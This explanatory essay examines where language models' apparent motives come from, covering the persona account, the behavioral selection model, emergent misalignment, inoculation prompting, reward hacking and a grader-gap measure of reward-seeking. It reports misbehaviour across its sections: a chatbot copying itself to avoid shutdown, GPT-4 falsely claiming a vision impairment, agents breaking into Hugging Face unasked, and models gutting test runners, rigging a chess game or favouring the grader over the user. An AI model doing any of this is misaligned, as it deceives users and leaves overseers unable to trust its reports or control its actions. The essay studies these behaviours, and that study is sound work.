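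In an experiment of this kind, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a user's message promising one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. In one version, heads meant a probability problem about dice and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it gave a much higher probability to the result that led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained network it came from usually gave the two results about equal probability.

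The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences affected more than the Assistant's own lines. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or it may have learned to write stories in which the Assistant gets what it prefers. The Assistant's traits may also appear in every character the network writes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but other behaviour is evidence against the network having strong aims of its own. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file.

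Optimisation could also produce a want that none of the characters has. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged, and it learns to switch to whichever character each user finds most engaging. Each character might be sincere and care nothing about engagement, yet the whole system would steer towards it. An interpretationist should then say that the system wants engagement.

### Stories about machines that want to live

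An April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine gives a more sceptical version of the imitation account, arguing that models' supposed will to survive comes from researchers' prompts, the text that models learn from, and the people who retell the results. For example, the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences how GPT-4 got past a test meant to keep out robots by hiring a person online to solve it and falsely claiming to have a vision impairment. But according to the transcripts, researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, and had given it an account, a false name and a credit card.

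The essay makes a similar complaint about Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher. Hinton told a London audience that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server and really didn't want anyone to shut it down. In the transcripts the essay quotes, researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost". Hinton told the essay's author that he had relied on a document about Claude 4, so the two may have been discussing different tests.

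An example from Marks and colleagues helps the sceptics' case. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is the standard example of a runaway machine's goal in writing about AI, and the model's training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in them.

A dramatic transcript can therefore be poor evidence of a want. But an imitated want can still affect what a system does. GPT-4 claimed a vision impairment to get past an obstacle to its task. Nobody told it to do this, and it probably drew the excuse from text about people who struggle with such tests. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, one of the essay's sceptics, says that systems with access to people's bank accounts could do catastrophic damage even if they were only role-playing. Three months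 after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to.

Hinton answers the sceptics with the argument from instrumental convergence, that an intelligent agent must survive to achieve its goals. Mitchell replies that a person who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources. The persona account gives her some support, because a character modelled on ordinary people might share their sense of proportion, though one modelled on HAL 9000 might not. Researchers have found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text makes the assistant behave worse, and that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI makes it behave better. Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to supply better role models.

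### Actors and drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares think we can infer little about what a model wants from its imitation of people. On the companion website to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they write that an AI doesn't have to become drunk to predict what drunk people will say, and doesn't have to become friendly to imitate friendly people. They call modern AIs "alien actresses". They compare a model to a prisoner in a box who has to predict a conversation between two utterly alien creatures and has trillions of examples to learn from.

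The comparison with an actor holds for prediction, but it is weaker for a model that takes actions. An actress who plays a drunk can drive home safely afterwards because she has a life outside the part. If a model has nothing comparable, we can predict what it will do from the part alone. When a model reliably writes what a friendly character would write, and its words run commands on a computer, it will do friendly things.

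Marks and colleagues distinguish faithful actors, who may have their own aims but set them aside while in character, from unfaithful actors, who distort the part. An actor playing Hamlet would be unfaithful if he had Hamlet demand higher pay for actors. An alien actress would be alarming only if she were unfaithful, and learning to predict text gives a model no obvious reason to be. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore depends on later training giving it one.

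How human-like a model's motives need to be also depends on how much power people give it. If one AI ruled the world and pursued its aims to the limit, small differences from human values might be disastrous, though few of us would trust a human in that position either. An assistant could have quite strange motives and still follow instructions, refuse to do serious harm and let people correct it. Image classifiers are a modest precedent. They handle most new pictures well, even though someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. The precedent is less reassuring for a system that searches hard for extreme options, since it may find the cases where its motives and ours differ.

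### Two motives with the same reward

Reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken the motives a model gets from imitation. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) explains how. It defines a motive as anything in the model that favours actions predicted to lead to a certain outcome. A motive gains influence when the actions it favours earn reward, so training can reinforce very different motives equally if they favour the same actions.

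Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes code and an automatic grader tests it. On each task, the model acts either on a wish to please the user or on a wish to satisfy the grader. The grader motive's share of the tasks, *g*, is 10% at first. If every test checks exactly what the user asked for, both motives lead to the same code and earn a reward of 1. With θ as the log-odds of *g*, the slope of the expected reward is

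d*J*/dθ = *g*(1 − *g*)(1 − 1) = 0

On average, training leaves the grader motive at 10%, however long it continues.

If 5% of the tests are wrong, a model acting on the user motive writes correct code, fails those tests and earns 0.95 on average. A model acting on the grader motive writes whatever the tests accept and still earns 1. The slope is now 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0045. With steps of size 1, the model acts on the grader motive in more than half the tasks after about 270 steps.

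Other motives could earn the same reward. A model that wanted power for some distant purpose might satisfy the grader because developers are unlikely to release a model that scores badly. A collection of habits might do just as well without any overall aim. The motives lead to different behaviour only in some situations:

| Motive | Sound test | Faulty test | In use, with nobody grading |
|---|---|---|---|
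| Please the user | Passes | Fails | Still tries to please the user |
| Satisfy the grader | Passes | Passes | Uncertain; may act as if a grader were present |
| Gain power for a later purpose | Passes | Passes | Seeks power if it has a good opportunity |
| Collection of habits | Passes | Passes if a habit fits | Mostly does what it did in training |

Developers could test whether a model wants reward by credibly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a model that wants reward to accept. A model that wanted to please its users would refuse, but a model that wanted power later might also refuse, so that developers would release it. The test could therefore detect a desire for reward but miss a desire for power, which is worse.

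In the example, imitation would account for the grader motive's initial 10%. It also affects which behaviours training can reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without picking up some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. The models' behaviour therefore stays closer to what they learned in pretraining.

### When learning to cheat spreads

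If training changes the character as well as the behaviour, teaching a model one kind of bad behaviour should bring out others. Researchers found this when they trained models on code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then expressed a desire to harm people, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. On the persona account, this happens because someone who slips flaws into a stranger's code is more likely to be malicious in general.

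Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a way to stop habits learned in training from spreading. In a simple test, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example, and removed the instruction afterwards. The model answered in English but still often used capitals. Because the instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, training changed its usual language less.

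Tan and colleagues used the same method on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment: flawed code, cheating on tests, and merely odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced later misbehaviour in all three, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. For the flawed code, a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the flaws had no such effect. This is good evidence that what a model learns from an example depends on what the example implies about the speaker. They can't yet explain why telling the finished model that it writes insecure code can still bring the wider misbehaviour back.

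These models learned by copying examples, but Anthropic reported in 2025 that the effect can also follow from reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov summarise that experiment in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026). Anthropic's researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating earned reward. The model then sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. Framing the cheating differently during training, as Tan and colleagues did, was one of three remedies that worked.

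In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with four models that anyone can download. They gave the models programming problems with three loopholes, one of which let a program exit before the tests could fail it. They trained some models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes. They told others about the loopholes in a prompt, with an instruction not to use them.

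The models cheated in most of these runs, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the four runs where models learned to cheat from the documents, they misbehaved in 15% to 65% of trials in a test about framing a colleague, but in at most 7.5% of trials in a set of questions about alignment. For two of the four models, reading the documents increased misbehaviour even before reinforcement learning began. Golechha and colleagues also trained one model under six framings, from forbidding the cheating to asking for it, and found no clear benefit from permitting it.

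Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and used only reinforcement learning, on coding tasks with many kinds of loopholes. One of their two models often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. It also replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models cheated more than before in settings they hadn't trained on, including Palisade's chess game against Stockfish. That supports the idea that o1-preview rigged its game out of a trained habit.

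Yet the two models scored close to zero on tests of wider misbehaviour, even after training under a prompt that called cheating evil, which should have suggested a very bad character. The same models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on examples of flawed code. Yudelson and Ivanov think their reinforcement learning gave the models a set of tricks and a slight drive to use them, rather than a new personality. They suggest that documents about cheating may lead a model to treat cheating as a single trait that goes with a malicious character.

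OpenAI's results are similarly mixed. In one study, rewarding wrong answers in a narrow area made a model misbehave more widely, and the model sometimes took on a different persona in its reasoning. In a later study, OpenAI found no such persona in a model that reasoned more and more about rewards during training. Supporters of the persona account can say that where misbehaviour failed to spread, the trained behaviour didn't imply a bad character. To test this explanation, they would have to measure what a model associates with the behaviour before training, and use that to predict the result.

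### Siding with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI measure reward-seeking, a motive that reinforcement learning might strengthen. In one example from late in a model's training, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

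A single answer like this might come from confusion about what the user wanted, so they devised a more careful test. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about coding style. In one copy's documents, graders reward a compact way of writing loops while OpenAI's leaders prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = share of compact loops when the grader prefers them − share when the leaders prefer them

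If the copies used compact loops 70% and 40% of the time, the gap would be 30 percentage points. A model that sided with the leaders would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the company's leaders, the gap stayed fairly small. In a test where the model had to break a promise to finish a task, the late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded much more than the early version's did. The researchers also checked the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Its gap on compact loops was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

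This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning adds something to a language model's apparent wants. Pretraining may still have supplied the underlying attitude, because human writing includes plenty of examples of exam candidates writing whatever the examiner likes. But the early and late versions of o3 had the same pretraining, so reward must have given that attitude more influence in the late version. The measure doesn't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else.

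The balance between imitation and reward may shift as developers do more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues expect that very large amounts of it could create aims that belong to no character, though they had not found their account any less useful during 2025, when such training grew a lot. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the selection account omits what an AI might come to want by reflecting on its motives. Many human motives come from culture rather than from selection among our ancestors, and the paper predicts the same for AI systems once they have better memories and can learn from one another while in use.
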